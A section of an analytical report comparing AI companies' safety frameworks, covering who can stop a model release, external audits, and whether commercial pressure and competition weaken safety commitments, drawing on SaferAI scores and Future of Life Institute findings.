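Few frameworks give anyone outside the chain of command the power to stop a release. SaferAI scored eight of the twelve companies at 0% on whether they have an executive risk officer, and seven at 0% on internal audits. Only OpenAI and Naver scored well on board oversight, with 90% each. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to end its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and says it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a deployment against the executives' wishes.

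Outside checks also have limits. G42 promises a yearly external audit, and the version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI scored promised outside reviews about once a year. But Anthropic's reviewers were to check whether the company had followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe. The institute's panel also noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their outside testers, who may be reluctant to upset a client.

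A chief executive can argue that someone has to be accountable for the final decision, and that a committee with a veto but no responsibility for the company would refuse too much. OpenAI's arrangement partly addresses this concern, because its board can reverse management's decisions. An audit wouldn't take the decision away from anyone, so companies without one can't use this argument to justify its absence.

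### Do reviewers blame commercial motives?

Several reviewers mention commercial pressure, but none shows that a company's source of income determines which risks its framework stresses. The Future of Life Institute says that competition "may reward profits over safety" and gives this as a reason for publishing its index, but its grades don't test that assumption. Stelling and colleagues say that in other industries, independent oversight helps stop commercial pressure from overriding safety. Anterola and colleagues warn that if one company adopts weaker thresholds, its competitors will feel pressure to follow.

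The institute's strongest evidence is about how companies behave. It finds that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI give reassuring messages about safety that don't match their companies' commercial behaviour or positions on legislation. It also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped promises to pause, in some cases because of what competitors might do. Russell said in the Future of Life Institute's summary that "the capabilities race has become more extreme". This evidence supports the view that competition weakens promises in general, but it doesn't explain why one company focuses on manipulation and another on sabotage.

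The institute also found that the same four companies gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026 and now seek defence partnerships. These looser rules do coincide with a new source of income, but the bans limited what customers could do and were not thresholds in a safety framework. One panel member accused companies of "safety-washing", or marketing their products as safer than the alternatives when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. If that is right, commercial motives could lead a company to write a longer framework as easily as a shorter one.

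In SaferAI's scoring, the five companies that mainly serve the public average 20%, and the seven that mainly serve businesses, developers and governments average 18%. The five leading developers average 25%, and the rest average 15%. Having a fuller framework is therefore more clearly associated with being close to the frontier than with the type of customer a company serves. However, G42 scored higher than three of the five leaders, and SaferAI helped it write its framework.
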